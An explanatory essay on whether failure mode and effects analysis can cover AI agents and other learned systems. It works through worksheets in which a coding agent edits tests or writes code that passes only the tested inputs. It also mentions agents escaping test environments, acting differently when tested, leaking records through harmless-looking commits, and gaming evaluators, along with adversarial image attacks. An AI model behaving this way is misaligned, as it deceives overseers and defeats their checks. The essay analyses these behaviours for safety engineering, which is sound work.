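# Can failure mode and effects analysis work for learned systems whose failures cannot be listed in advance?

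## How failure mode and effects analysis works, and what training changes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for working out how a system could fail before it does. Analysts go through the system function by function, or part by part, and write down each failure mode, which is a specific way a part, function or process step fails to do what it should. They trace the causes and effects of each failure mode, rate it, and decide what to change. The result is a table with one row per failure mode. Makers of aircraft, cars and semiconductors use the method, as do hospitals and food companies.

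Some reliability engineers now want to use failure mode and effects analysis on learned systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data or rewards rather than from written rules. This is difficult because the analysis covers only the failure modes that people list, and some failures of a learned system are unknown until they happen.

### Origins

The US military issued the first FMEA procedure in 1949, but accounts of the method's origin differ. According to *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1993), a handbook from the Reliability Analysis Center, an information centre sponsored by the Department of Defense, NASA originated the method to make space hardware more reliable. NASA's contractors adopted it only around the early 1960s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that the literature is inconsistent about both the year and the inventor. Ford and Toyota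 were both already using the method in 1977, the year some writers say Ford created it.

Much of the later practice is based on the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), known to engineers as MIL-STD-1629A. Criticality analysis is a second stage, in which analysts rank the failure modes by severity and probability. The Pentagon cancelled the standard in 1998 without replacing it, but military and space projects still use it.

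### Filling in the worksheet

Under the 1980 standard, analysts first define what each function of the system should do, in which phase of a mission and in what conditions, and what will count as a failure. They draw block diagrams to show which functions depend on which, and then name the failure modes. To help them, the Department of Defense supplied a short list of prompts. For every function, analysts ask whether it could operate too early, fail to start on time, fail to stop, work only intermittently, lose its output, or give a degraded output. A final prompt covers any other failures the particular system might have. Safety analysts call prompts of this kind guide words.

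For each failure mode, the analysts record the probable causes and trace the effects from the item itself to the assembly around it and then to the whole system. They assign one of four severity categories based on the worst consequence the failure could have, from catastrophic (a death, or the loss of an aircraft or ship) to minor (an unscheduled repair). They note how an operator would detect the failure and what in the design would compensate for it. Then they recommend a change or give their reasons for accepting the risk.

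The Reliability Analysis Center analyzed an aircraft's radio receiver as an example. The antenna's function is to conduct the transmitted signal, and one of its three failure modes is "no reception". The local effect is that the antenna cannot pick up the transmission. At the next level up, the receiver loses its signal, and at the top level, the pilot loses contact with the control tower. Built-in test equipment would alert the pilot immediately with an alarm, but nothing in the design compensates for the failure. The analysts gave this failure mode the highest severity rating and used their own judgement to assign it the highest probability level, which made it the most critical of the 21 failure modes in the table. They recommended adding a second antenna and a backup radio.

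Practice varies on who does the analysis. The Reliability Analysis Center thought that a design engineer, reliability engineer or independent evaluator could do it alone if they understood the system thoroughly. Hospitals prefer a team from several disciplines. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review of methods for nuclear plant instrumentation and control, Teikari (2014) advises teams to draw the block diagram or flowchart first, so that everyone has the same system in mind, and suggests brainstorming as one way to find the failure modes.

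Analysts normally treat each failure as the only one in the system, but if nobody would notice a failure, they also consider what a second one would do. They leave some failures out, even when analysing a radio. The Department of Defense asked contractors for "all predictable failure modes", but in the receiver example the Reliability Analysis Center took only the most likely ones, reasoning that analysing the rest could raise the cost and delay the schedule without much effect on the results. The selection was good if the engineers knew which failures were likely, as they generally did with radios.

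### Design, process and functional FMEA

A design FMEA examines the finished product, a process FMEA examines the steps used to make it, and a functional FMEA lists the ways a function's output can be wrong, whatever the internal cause. For a hydraulic valve, a row in the design FMEA might be "seal leaks". The corresponding row might be "assembler fits the wrong seal" in a process FMEA and "fluid flows when the valve should be shut" in a functional FMEA.

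Barsalou was surprised to find that the earliest analyses were closest to design FMEA, since process FMEA now seems to get the most attention. The 1980 standard already allowed functional analysis when engineers could not yet identify individual parts or when the system was too complex to work up from them. Engineers usually did the functional analysis early, from a block diagram, and finished with a part-by-part analysis once they had drawings and a parts list.

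Functional rows can be plain enough to understand without knowing the code. Teikari reports that engineers reviewed the FMEA of a Korean reactor protection system and identified three hazards to which its software could contribute. The software could fail to send a shutdown signal when the reactor needed one, send one when the reactor did not need it, or fail to give the control room sound information about its own status.

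### The three ratings

The Reliability Analysis Center described process FMEA in 1993 as a new method, and with it came three ratings, each from 1 to 10.

Severity is how serious the effect of the failure would be for the user. Occurrence is how likely the cause is to arise and produce the failure mode. When rating occurrence, the team gives credit only for controls that prevent the cause, and assumes that nobody catches the defect before it reaches the customer. For detection, the team assumes that the cause has already happened and asks whether the existing checks would stop the defect from leaving the factory. Occasional random inspection gets almost no credit because it would probably miss an isolated defect, but sampling on a statistical plan counts as a valid control.

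A high detection rating means that the failure is hard to detect, the opposite of what the name suggests. In a Siemens guide, 1 means that testing is certain to catch the fault, 3 means a high probability that tests will catch it, and 9 or 10 means that the fault will reach the customer unnoticed.

The team then multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

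The risk priority number (RPN) lies between 1 and 1,000. The team starts with the rows that have the highest RPNs and the highest occurrence ratings, takes corrective action, then rates those rows again and calculates new RPNs. People disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply such ratings. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with a rating of how much a row needs further action.

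An occurrence rating can rest on a great deal of evidence or on hardly any. Where engineers have failure data for a part, they can skip the ten-point scale and calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

criticality = β × α × λ × *t*

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that such a failure leads to the stated loss, and *t* is the operating time. A worked example in the Reliability Analysis Center's handbook is a burglar alarm whose power supply contains a zener diode, a component that holds a voltage steady. The diode fails 0.345 times per million hours. A fifth of these failures are short circuits, a short circuit always disables the alarm, and the alarm runs for 43,800 hours over ten years. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.003, or three disabled alarms per thousand from this cause alone. The calculation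 relies on records of how a great many similar diodes have failed.

### One row for a coding agent

An AI agent is a learned model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a task. Suppose that a company has a coding agent with permission to change its code. The company also keeps a set of tests, small programs that run the code and check the results. Some of the tests are failing, and a developer asks the agent to make them pass. What the developer wants is for the agent to find the fault in the code and repair it. But the agent can also get a test to pass by rewriting the test so that it accepts the faulty result. In an FMEA worksheet, that possibility might look like this:

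| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Make failing tests pass by repairing the code |
| Failure mode | The agent edits the test instead of the fault |
| Possible cause | Training rewarded passing tests, however the agent got them to pass |
| Effect | The fault stays in the code, now behind a passing test, and can reach customers |
| Current control | A developer reviews the agent's changes before they go live |
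| Severity | 7 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection | 3 |
| RPN | 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 |

The ratings are illustrative and not based on measurement. Severity 7 means a serious fault in a product that nobody's life depends on, and occurrence 4 means something that happens occasionally. Detection 3 is a fairly good rating, based on the assumption that a reviewer who sees a test file among the changes will ask why it is there.

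Suppose the company acts on the row and makes the test files read-only for the agent. The team might lower the occurrence rating to 2, which would halve the RPN to 42. A fix like this could well be enough for a leaking seal, but it is less clear that it is enough for the agent, which might still write code that returns the expected answer only for the tested inputs. That would be a different failure mode, and the table would cover it only if somebody had thought of it. It would probably have a worse detection rating, since no test file would appear among the changes.

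### What training changes

A hydraulic valve has a specified function, and the physics of how it fails is known. The Reliability Analysis Center's catalogue of parts lists three failure modes for it: leaking (77% of failures), sticking closed (12%) and sticking open (11%). These shares are the α values in the criticality formula. For any part, they sum to one when all its failure modes are listed, so the calculation depends on being able to complete the list.

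An FMEA of the valve therefore relies on two reasonable assumptions. The first is that people who know the system can name its important failure modes in advance. The second is that they can estimate the chance of catching each one, and that the estimate remains valid while the system is in use.

Conventional software strained the first assumption decades ago. A program does not wear out. It fails when an input reaches a design error that has been there since a programmer made it. In 1980 the Department of Defense avoided the problem by writing, "This standard does not apply to software." Unlike its entry for the valve, the Reliability Analysis Center's catalogue entry for software lists the causes of failure: design changes 46%, design errors 41%, user error 7%, documentation error 6%. An engineer cannot learn from these what a program will do wrong.

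According to Teikari, engineers know the failure modes of hardware quite well from operating experience and manufacturers' instructions, but those of software components are "generally unknown". Analysts of software therefore tend to stay at the level of functions and rely on the experience of software experts. Teikari also held that nobody can estimate failure probabilities for software, since a program is either correct or incorrect and engineers would fix any part they knew to be incorrect. I think this goes too far only for programs whose inputs vary, since such a program can have an undiscovered error and still fail at a measurable rate.

 

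Still, a programmer can find, read and change the lines of a conventional program that calculate an invoice, and leave the rest alone. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights together until the model's outputs score well, and the finished model has no separate component for each behaviour. An engineer therefore cannot find the part that edits tests and look it up in a catalogue. Without a list of parts, engineers cannot follow the functional analysis with a part-by-part one, as they used to.

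Retraining makes the analysis harder to keep up to date. The Reliability Analysis Center told engineers who changed a design to repeat the analysis for the redesigned sections. That is sensible for a circuit with a new diode, but a retrained model has no separate redesigned section to analyse. Training an agent to stop editing tests adjusts weights that its other behaviour also depends on, so it can change how the agent writes code, how it describes its own changes, or when it stops to ask for help.

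Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI agents and count retraining as a repair. They also say that evidence of reliability "expires when the model, corpus, or tool chain changes", where the corpus is the set of documents from which a system retrieves information. These two ideas are hard to reconcile. Pan and colleagues want companies to retest whatever parts a change affects. A mechanic who replaces a seal can do this without inspecting the whole machine again, but after retraining it is hard to name a part that the change did not affect.

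They also describe a failure in which each component, taken by itself, appears to have worked. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An analyst who goes down a list of components and asks how each could fail might miss this failure.

The second assumption also holds less well for a learned model. In the coding example, the detection score of 3 depends on how the current model behaves. If it rewrites whole test files, a reviewer will probably notice. After retraining, it might change one number in a long test, and the same reviewer following the same procedure might miss it. A model can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, unlike a valve, which leaks at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching.

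Engineers and researchers have responded in three ways. Some keep the table but fill it with training steps that can go wrong or ways the output can be wrong. Others build up the list from failures observed in testing and use. A third group starts from the losses they want to prevent and asks how control of the system could become unsafe, as in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

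## The view that failures can be listed by training step or by outward effect

Engineers normally start the table with a list of parts. Training doesn't give them one, but they can keep most of the method by putting something else in the first column. Some list the steps in training a model, because people carry out those steps and know how they tend to go wrong. Others list the ways an action can go wrong as seen from outside, because there are only a few of these, however many causes they have.

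### Training as a production process

Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* gives several reasons why engineers at Siemens find learned systems hard to assess, including that the specification consists of examples and that a model is hard to divide into parts a person can understand. The process of building a model can be divided into steps, however, so Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) applied process FMEA to machine learning (ML) in *Introducing the ML FMEA*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and Seifert works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

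They divide the work, or "pipeline", into eleven steps. A team decides what data it needs, collects the data, brings it together in one place, checks it, and cleans and transforms it. The team then trains a model, tunes it and analyses its errors. Finally, it deploys the model on the hardware that will run it, validates it on data the model has not seen, and watches how it performs in use.

The template keeps the usual columns for effect, severity, occurrence, detection, RPN, recommended action and owner, and a team uses them as it would for a factory. Four other columns are prefilled with the pipeline step, the failure mode, its possible causes, and a control from ordinary machine-learning practice. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" link a step to its failure modes.

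The template's ready-made entries are a large part of its appeal. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, says that one drawback of FMEA for AI is that the analysis can only be as good as the team's expertise. A team that uses the template starts with mistakes others have already thought of. The template is also meant to help two groups who often misunderstand each other, the developers who train models and the assessors who judge whether a product is safe.

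### One row in full

One row for the data-cleaning step starts from the guide word "missing". The failure mode is insufficient processing of the data, the cause is poor handling of missing values, and the control is a standard procedure for cleaning data. The remaining columns are blank until a team applies the row to a product.

Suppose that the product is a truck's system for recognising obstacles, and that the truck's radar loses some readings in heavy rain. A cleaning program deletes every recording that has a missing value. Hardly any heavy rain remains in the training data, so the finished model is worse at recognising obstacles in it. The completed row might look like this:

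| Column | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data | Template |
| Guide word | Missing | Template |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing | Template |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values | Template |
| Control | Standard data-cleaning procedure | Template |
| Effect | The truck overlooks an obstacle in heavy rain | Team |
| Severity | 10 | Team |
| Occurrence | 4 | Team |
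| Detection | 7 | Team |
| RPN | 10 × 4 × 7 = 280 | Team |
| Recommended action | Count the deleted recordings for each kind of weather | Team |
| Owner | Head of data collection | Team |

The ratings are again illustrative. Detection gets a poor 7 because the test data may have passed through the same cleaning program. If so, it also contains hardly any heavy rain, and the model will do well on it. Schmitt and colleagues warn elsewhere in their list, under model validation, that test data derived from the training data can make a model seem more reliable than it is, and they recommend collecting an independent set.

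Some of the ready-made controls fit their causes only loosely. If a team has built poor input variables for the model, the suggested control is to document the transformations, which would help someone trace the mistake later but not prevent it. If the team has chosen the wrong algorithm, the suggested control is to tune its settings automatically. Two months later, at Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the authors made better suggestions: make sure the team understands the problem, document what the data are like, and train two or three kinds of model to compare them. A team that ticked off the controls without checking them against the causes could have less protection than it would expect from the table.

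Other rows are very good. In one, a deployed model that continues to learn might learn something wrong that no test has covered, and the control is to switch off learning after deployment. This prevents the failure mode without anyone having to guess what the model might have learned.

### What the standards ask for

Schmitt and colleagues developed the ML FMEA partly because they found that standards for AI gave few instructions. They say ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety (whether safety equipment works when needed), recommends a process FMEA for training but gives little guidance on how to do one. They say ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, requires analyses to show that engineers have applied rigour and best practice to the pipeline. They offer their method as help with both the process FMEA and these analyses.

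At the Torc event, the authors explained that the completed table would go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A safety case needs evidence about both the product and the process that produced it. Driving in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads provides evidence about the truck, and the ML FMEA provides evidence about how the team made the model. An assessor could reasonably accept the table as a sign of careful work, but it would provide little evidence about how the truck behaves in the rain.

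### The promised demonstration

In 2025 the method was still a concept, and the paper left a demonstration of its benefits to future work. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, April 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and calls the method "proven". The abstract presents these applications as illustrations of the safety benefits but gives no count of failures found or avoided, so "proven" seems too strong.

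The changes they made after applying the method are more informative. They added a "Step Zero", in which a team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, and a step for constructing the labels or rewards from which a model learns. They also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous for machine learning.

The step for labels and rewards would have helped with the coding agent, if the agent edits tests because training rewarded any passing test. None of the eleven steps of 2025 was about choosing a reward, so the template would not have prompted a team to think about it. With the new step, a team could write a row in which the failure mode is "an edited test earns the same reward as repaired code" and the control is to score the agent on tests it cannot change. The omission shows that even a list of steps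 can have gaps, but gaps of this kind are fairly easy to fix, and the fix benefits every later model.

### When every step goes right

The authors summed up their premise at the event as "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". This is usually true in a factory because there is a drawing of the finished part. If every step is done correctly, the part matches the drawing, and an inspector can measure it to confirm that. A learned system has no such drawing to check against.

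An experiment with medical images shows how a model can fail although its developers made no obvious mistake. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, trained a model to outline the liver in computed tomography (CT) scans, using a published set of images from 131 patients. On images it had not seen, the model's outlines agreed well with the correct ones, scoring 0.857 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers, who work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital, then altered a scan according to this formula:

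*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*C*)

Here *x* is the original scan, *C* is the model's error, and ∇ₓ*C* is, for each pixel, how the error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The formula brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the error. A person could hardly see the difference, but the model's outline of the liver was clearly worse.

Nothing in the experiment corresponds to a badly executed step. It would be sensible to add a row for the weakness to the ML FMEA, with training on altered images as the control, but no one could have written that row until researchers had discovered the weakness by probing finished models. Mercolli and colleagues also cite work showing that training on altered images makes a model less accurate.

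Much the same is true of the coding agent. Suppose its developers collected suitable data, counted the passing tests correctly and validated the agent on new tasks, yet it still occasionally edits a test. Afterwards, they can attribute this to a failure in the reward step, since the reward did not express what they wanted. The same explanation fits any unwanted behaviour that training produces, so it does not help a team foresee a particular one.

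The ML FMEA does not claim to have solved this. When an audience member asked how the method would cover "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody has thought of, the presenters answered that it was one tool among many. Going through the steps with a group of experts might reveal some of these failures, which should leave fewer for later analyses to find. Someone also asked about hallucination, in which a model produces something that has no basis in its input. The presenters replied that engineers would still have to study the limitations of the whole vehicle, and could then use the ML FMEA to trace a bad output to its source. Otherwise, an analyst might conclude that the model needed more training data when the data were adequate but people had systematically mislabelled them.

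This use of the table seems sound even if the premise is doubtful, but it requires someone to have found the bad output first. The authors insisted that a team must begin with a hazard analysis, and said that a safety assessor would not be happy with an ML FMEA done in isolation. They made that analysis part of the method by adding Step Zero. The ML FMEA therefore now depends on people being able to identify what the finished system could do wrong, regardless of what happened in training.

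### Listing what can go wrong from outside

Nuclear engineers had a similar discussion about digital controls in November 2014, recorded in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015). Several members of the committee that advises the Commission on reactor safety objected to the usual definition of a software failure. They pointed out that software, like a human operator, can do the wrong thing as well as fail to do the right one. John Stetkar, who chaired the meeting, thought analysts needed to decide what counted as undesired behaviour and find out how often it happened, but did not need to deal with the internal state of every component.

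An experiment described at the same meeting shows that this can work. Researchers ran 10,000 simulated tests on a control system from a test reactor in Idaho. In one test, the system failed to send a shutdown signal when it should have. They repeated that test about 100 times and could not reproduce the failure. Even without knowing the cause, an analyst could enter "shutdown signal missing" in a table and roughly estimate how rare it was.

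To find such failure modes, analysts can use guide words, as in hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. The team takes each flow in a plant and asks what would happen if there were no flow, more of it, less of it, or a flow in the opposite direction. At the 2014 meeting, researchers from the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for electricity companies, described using guide words in a similar way for the functions of a nuclear plant, starting with effects and tracing them back to causes. The prompts in the Pentagon's 1980 standard are similar. That standard did not cover software, but newer ones do, such as SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), which applies to "any product, process, or software".

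### Guide words for a coding agent

An AI agent acts through a limited number of tools, so a team can go through them one at a time. One of the coding agent's actions is to commit a change, which means saving it in the company's shared record of the code. Six guide words produce this list:

| Guide word | How the commit could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent reports that it has repaired the fault but commits nothing |
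| Unwanted | The developer asked only for an explanation, and the agent commits a change |
| Wrong | The new code gives correct answers only for the inputs in the tests |
| Early | The agent commits before the tests have finished running |
| Late | A colleague has since changed the same file, and the agent's commit undoes that work |
| Wrong target | The agent changes the test instead of the faulty file, or changes the version that customers use instead of the trial version |

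The edited test from the worksheet is now under "wrong target", and the code that works only for the tested inputs is under "wrong". The team found both without needing to know how training might produce them.

The six words cover every failure if a commit is described only by its content, time and target. If the task requires a commit and the agent makes none, the commit is missing. If the agent makes a commit that the task does not require, the commit is unwanted. If the task requires a commit and the agent makes one, it can differ from the required commit in its content (wrong), its time (early or late) or its target (wrong target). A commit that matches in all three respects is the one the task required.

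In real tasks, programmers can repair most faults in many acceptable ways, so there is no single required commit to compare with, and someone has to judge whether the agent's version is good enough. The description also covers only one commit at a time. An agent might commit a change that gives a program access to customer records and, a week later, another that sends some of those records to an outside service. A reviewer could find each change reasonable on its own. For this reason, Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring whole sequences of actions.

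Agents working together can fail in ways that no list for a single agent would contain. In a Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. The agents may misunderstand each other, or repeat each other's errors until the errors look like agreement. A team could also apply the guide words to the messages between agents, asking what happens if a message is missing, late or wrong. That would catch some misunderstandings, but probably not a false consensus in which every message arrived on time and looked sensible.

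### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues also combine outward effects with causes in a single table, which they call an AI-FMEA. They sort failures into four levels:

- Level 1 is the failure of a technical component, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction or a data source that changes its format.
- Level 2 is a failure in the loop by which an agent observes, decides and acts. It might choose the wrong tool, rely on an outdated memory or retry a failed step without end.
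- Level 3 is conduct that breaks a requirement such as authorisation, honesty, privacy or safety.
- Level 4 is a failure in how several agents interact or in how people govern them.

Their example is a group of cybersecurity tests in which agents affected real systems outside the test environment. They put the discovery of a way out at level 1, the agent's continuing after that at level 2, the unauthorised effects on real systems at level 3, and weak oversight of the test at level 4. Because one incident can appear at every level, the levels are unsuitable for counting failures, but they are useful for finding places to prevent another incident.

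The summary table has twelve rows, including drift (when conditions change after training), hallucination, memory poisoning and unsafe actions. For each failure mode, Pan and colleagues give the level, typical causes, signals for detecting it, and engineering controls. For hallucination, the signals include missing citations and contradictions with the source, and the controls include checking where each claim came from. Pan and colleagues give no numerical ratings for severity, occurrence or detection.

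Without ratings, a company cannot use the table to decide what to fix first, but it would be hard to give meaningful ratings for AI systems in general. Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how bad its consequences would be. They leave the consequences out of their analysis because these depend so much on the deployment. An agent that deletes the wrong file does little harm in a trial copy but might do a great deal in a hospital's records, so each company would have to add its own ratings.

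More awkwardly, failures in some rows can cause failures in others. Drift can lead to a hallucination and then to an unsafe action, so one chain of events would take up three rows. The row for unsafe actions is closest to a list by outward effect. Its typical causes are ambiguous procedures, excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo the action. Most of these are in the arrangements around the model, and the row includes nothing about why training might have made an agent inclined to act this way. A developer who wanted to retrain the agent would need that information, though someone who wanted to contain it might not.

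### Three causes for a wrong prediction

In 2022, Mercolli and colleagues had already largely treated the model as a black box. They analysed an imaging process in which a model marks possible tumours on a scan and physicians then decide on the treatment. They acknowledge that many things can go wrong in training a model, but their table reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to three: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an unsuitable input. The unstable model has by far the highest RPN, 240, because they assumed the worst about it, including that nobody would notice its errors.

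They then drew a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted outcome to its possible causes. The outcome here is that a patient receives the wrong treatment. A faulty model output can contribute to this only if the physicians also fail to recognise the error. Engineers call this an "and" gate because both things must happen. The hospital could therefore concentrate its checks on the physicians' decision, then go back to the table and give the model a better detection rating.

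Mercolli and colleagues conclude that a hospital can always fit a model safely into its work, regardless of how robust or interpretable the model is. They compare this to proton therapy, which treats cancer with a particle accelerator. Almost countless components of the accelerator could fail at any time, but hospitals use it safely because they have designed the process around it to allow for such failures.

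How much protection the "and" gate gives can be written as a product of two probabilities:

P(error reaches the prescription) = P(model is wrong) × P(physicians miss it, given that the model is wrong)

Suppose the model is wrong in 3% of cases. If physicians miss one error in twenty, an error reaches the prescription in 15 cases out of 10,000. If they miss half, it happens in 150. The share they miss depends on what the errors look like. An outline drawn around the wrong organ is obvious, but a small tumour that the model has left unmarked may be easy to overlook, especially for a hurried physician who has come to trust the model. To estimate that share, the hospital needs to know something about how the model fails, so the model's inner workings matter more than the conclusion implies.

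Mercolli and colleagues recommend several barriers so that hospitals do not rely on the physicians alone. They also want each hospital to have its own test set that includes corrupted and deliberately misleading images. The hospital would run the test periodically and could use it to look for changes after a software update. Extra barriers help most if they fail for different reasons. For example, a company might have a second AI agent review the coding agent's commits, but Reid and colleagues warn that agents with similar underlying models can share weaknesses. The reviewer could then miss exactly the errors that the first agent makes.

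### How much "wrong" covers

The list of guide words is complete because "wrong" can mean almost anything. A wrong commit could be code that works only for the tested inputs, code that rounds an invoice incorrectly, or code that writes customers' passwords to a file that every employee can read. A team cannot sensibly give these one severity rating. It cannot give them one detection rating either, since a test might catch the rounding error but would probably not check for exposed passwords. To rate the row, the team has to divide it into more specific rows, which again depend on what its members happen to think of.

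Listing by training step has the same weakness. The row "The reward does not express what the developers want" covers every bad lesson an agent could learn from its reward, but a team can't tell from it which one the agent will learn. In both versions, the broad rows cover every failure, but a team can rate and test only the specific ones. An experienced team might still do well with the specific rows, and researchers who sort the logs of working agents can add more.

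Teams can also divide "wrong" by what the action would harm. This requires less imagination than dividing it by cause, because a company knows what it has to protect much better than it knows what a model has learned. The coding agent's commits can affect the company's money, its customers' data, the availability of its service and perhaps a few other things. The resulting rows are still broad, but each could have its own severity rating.

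### Limiting the harm without knowing the cause

Defenders of listing by outward effect can accept that "wrong" is vague and reply that a broad row is often enough to choose a control. *Machine Learning in Production*, a Carnegie Mellon University course (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), gives the example of a driverless train that must not depart until all its doors are closed. An engineer could meet this requirement with a switch that holds the brakes on while any door is open. The switch would work whether the train's model had misread a camera image, learned bad behavior from its training data or received a malicious instruction.

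Pan and colleagues propose much the same for agents. They argue that a company should specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restrict its authority as it would an untrusted account's. Their controls for unsafe actions apply easily to the coding agent. Under least privilege, the agent has only the permissions its task requires, so it can commit to a trial version of the code but not to the version that customers use. An independent gate, a separate program that the agent cannot alter, checks each action against the authorised task before it takes effect. A person must confirm some actions before the agent can take them. Rollback lets the company restore the earlier version.

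The response can also grow with the danger. Pan and colleagues suggest extra logging for a minor concern, then pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action, and finally isolating the whole system. A company can test these controls by measuring the share of unsafe actions they stop before anything outside the system is affected, without needing to know why the agent attempted them.

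Their formula for risk helps to show why this is attractive when occurrence is unknown:

*R* ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second term is the average severity of a violation. If a control guarantees that no violation can cost more than *s*, then *R* cannot be greater than *s*, even if the agent violates its rules every time. Pan and colleagues also think that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If so, limiting the worst ones greatly reduces the average. Suppose 99 violations out of 100 cost $100 each and the last costs $1 million. The average is about $10,100. If permissions and rollback limit the worst case to $5,000, the average falls to $149, even though violations are just as frequent.

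The argument is sound as long as the limit holds, which it does for some rows in the table. If the agent has no permission to change the version that customers use, a commit sent there by mistake will fail. If the agent undoes a colleague's work, the company can restore the file within minutes. Rollback is less useful when the harm has already spread outside the company. For example, removing code that sent customer records to an outside service does not bring the records back. Confirmation depends on the developer noticing what is wrong with the change, and a developer who has to confirm fifty commits a day may stop reading them closely.

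Permissions also help little when the gate cannot distinguish a harmful action from a useful one. The coding agent's job is to change the invoice program, so it needs permission to do that. A commit that repairs the program and one that makes it work only for the tested inputs change the same file, with the same permission, at the same point in the task. Narrower permissions would block both. To block only the second, the company needs a test or a reviewer that can tell them apart, which requires someone to know what kind of mistake to look for.

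## The view that the list should grow from observed failures

Some engineers treat the FMEA of a learned system as a running record rather than a forecast to finish before release, because the mistakes an agent makes can help show which ones to look for. The team starts with the failures it can think of and adds a row when a test or a customer turns up one that is not in the table. As records accumulate, the team replaces guessed ratings with ratings based on counts.

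Suppose the company releases its coding agent when the table has a row for the edited test and a few others. In the second week, a reviewer notices that the agent has silenced an error message instead of repairing the error. Nobody had thought of this failure, but the team can now add it to the table, search the agent's earlier commits for other cases, and base the occurrence rating on what it finds.

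### Failure reporting and reliability growth

In 1985 the US Department of Defense introduced a standard for a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a routine for learning from observed failures. Whoever sees a failure reports it on a standard form, and an engineer looks for the cause. The team corrects the design or the process, then checks that the failure has stopped recurring. Pan and colleagues want companies to follow the same routine for AI systems alongside an FMEA.

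If the corrections work, failures become rarer as testing goes on, which engineers call reliability growth. *Military Handbook: Reliability Growth Management* argues for planning on this growth on the grounds that the first prototypes of a technologically advanced system always have serious deficiencies that nobody could have foreseen early in the design. Developers test the prototypes to expose these problems, and the final reliability depends on how many fixes they make and how well the fixes work. Learned systems fit this description well, although according to EverySpec, an online archive of standards, a 2009 revision of the handbook was not intended for planning the growth of software reliability.

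The 2011 edition, *MIL HDBK 189C*, includes a "fix effectiveness factor", the share of a failure mode's rate that a fix removes. If failure mode *i* occurs at rate λᵢ and its fix has effectiveness *d*ᵢ, then:

failure rate after fixes = Σ (1 − *d*ᵢ) λᵢ + *u*

Here *u* is the combined rate of the failure modes that nobody has observed yet. Fixes reduce it only by luck. Engineers can try to estimate it, for example with a model described by CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre. The model gives the share of the initial failure rate that testing has exposed so far.

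There is some evidence that learned systems become more reliable over time. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, in which a driverless car leaves autonomous mode, from four companies' tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled the expected number in a month as the miles driven multiplied by exp(α + β*t*), where *t* is the month and a negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling. The rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo and Zoox had no clear trend, although Waymo had the lowest rate of the four. Repairs may not have caused the improvement, since the companies may also have changed their routes or fleets. Disengagement counts also leave out dangers that nobody reacted to.

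These figures are useful only alongside a measure of how much the agent was used. Ten edited tests in a month mean little unless the team knows whether the agent attempted a hundred tasks or a hundred thousand. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring use in hours of work or tool calls, and point out that published stories about AI incidents almost never include such a number.

### Repairing a trained model

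Pan and colleagues count retraining, a revised policy and a tighter gate as repairs to an AI system. The company could retrain the coding agent with a reward that penalises edited tests, rewrite its instructions, or make the test files read-only. A programmer can check the new file permission in minutes, but retraining may have side effects anywhere in the agent's behaviour.

The formula for reliability growth therefore needs another term, *n*, for failures that the repairs introduce:

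failure rate after repairs = Σ (1 − *d*ᵢ) λᵢ + *u* + *n*

Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the agent edits a test 8 times, writes code that works only for the tested inputs 4 times, and fails once in a way nobody has noticed. Retraining removes 90% of the edited tests and half of the narrow code, which reduces the total from 13 failures to 0.8 + 2 + 1 = 3.8. But it also makes the agent less likely to edit tests when it should, and 3 times in 1,000 tasks the agent leaves a mistaken test unchanged when the developer has asked for a correction. The total is then 6.8, which is still lower than 13, but a team that counted only edited tests would think it had removed 90% of the problem.

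A repair can also seem to work when it has not. Pan and colleagues warn that an AI system that updates itself may get a higher score by exploiting the evaluator. An agent trained against a program that detects edited tests might learn to edit them in ways the program misses. The company would then record fewer failures and lower the occurrence rating, even though the failure mode was as common as before. Pan and colleagues recommend giving every update a version number, having it tested independently, and comparing failures before and after. The comparison should cover the whole table, including rows the repair was not meant to affect.

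### Incident reports in a radiotherapy department

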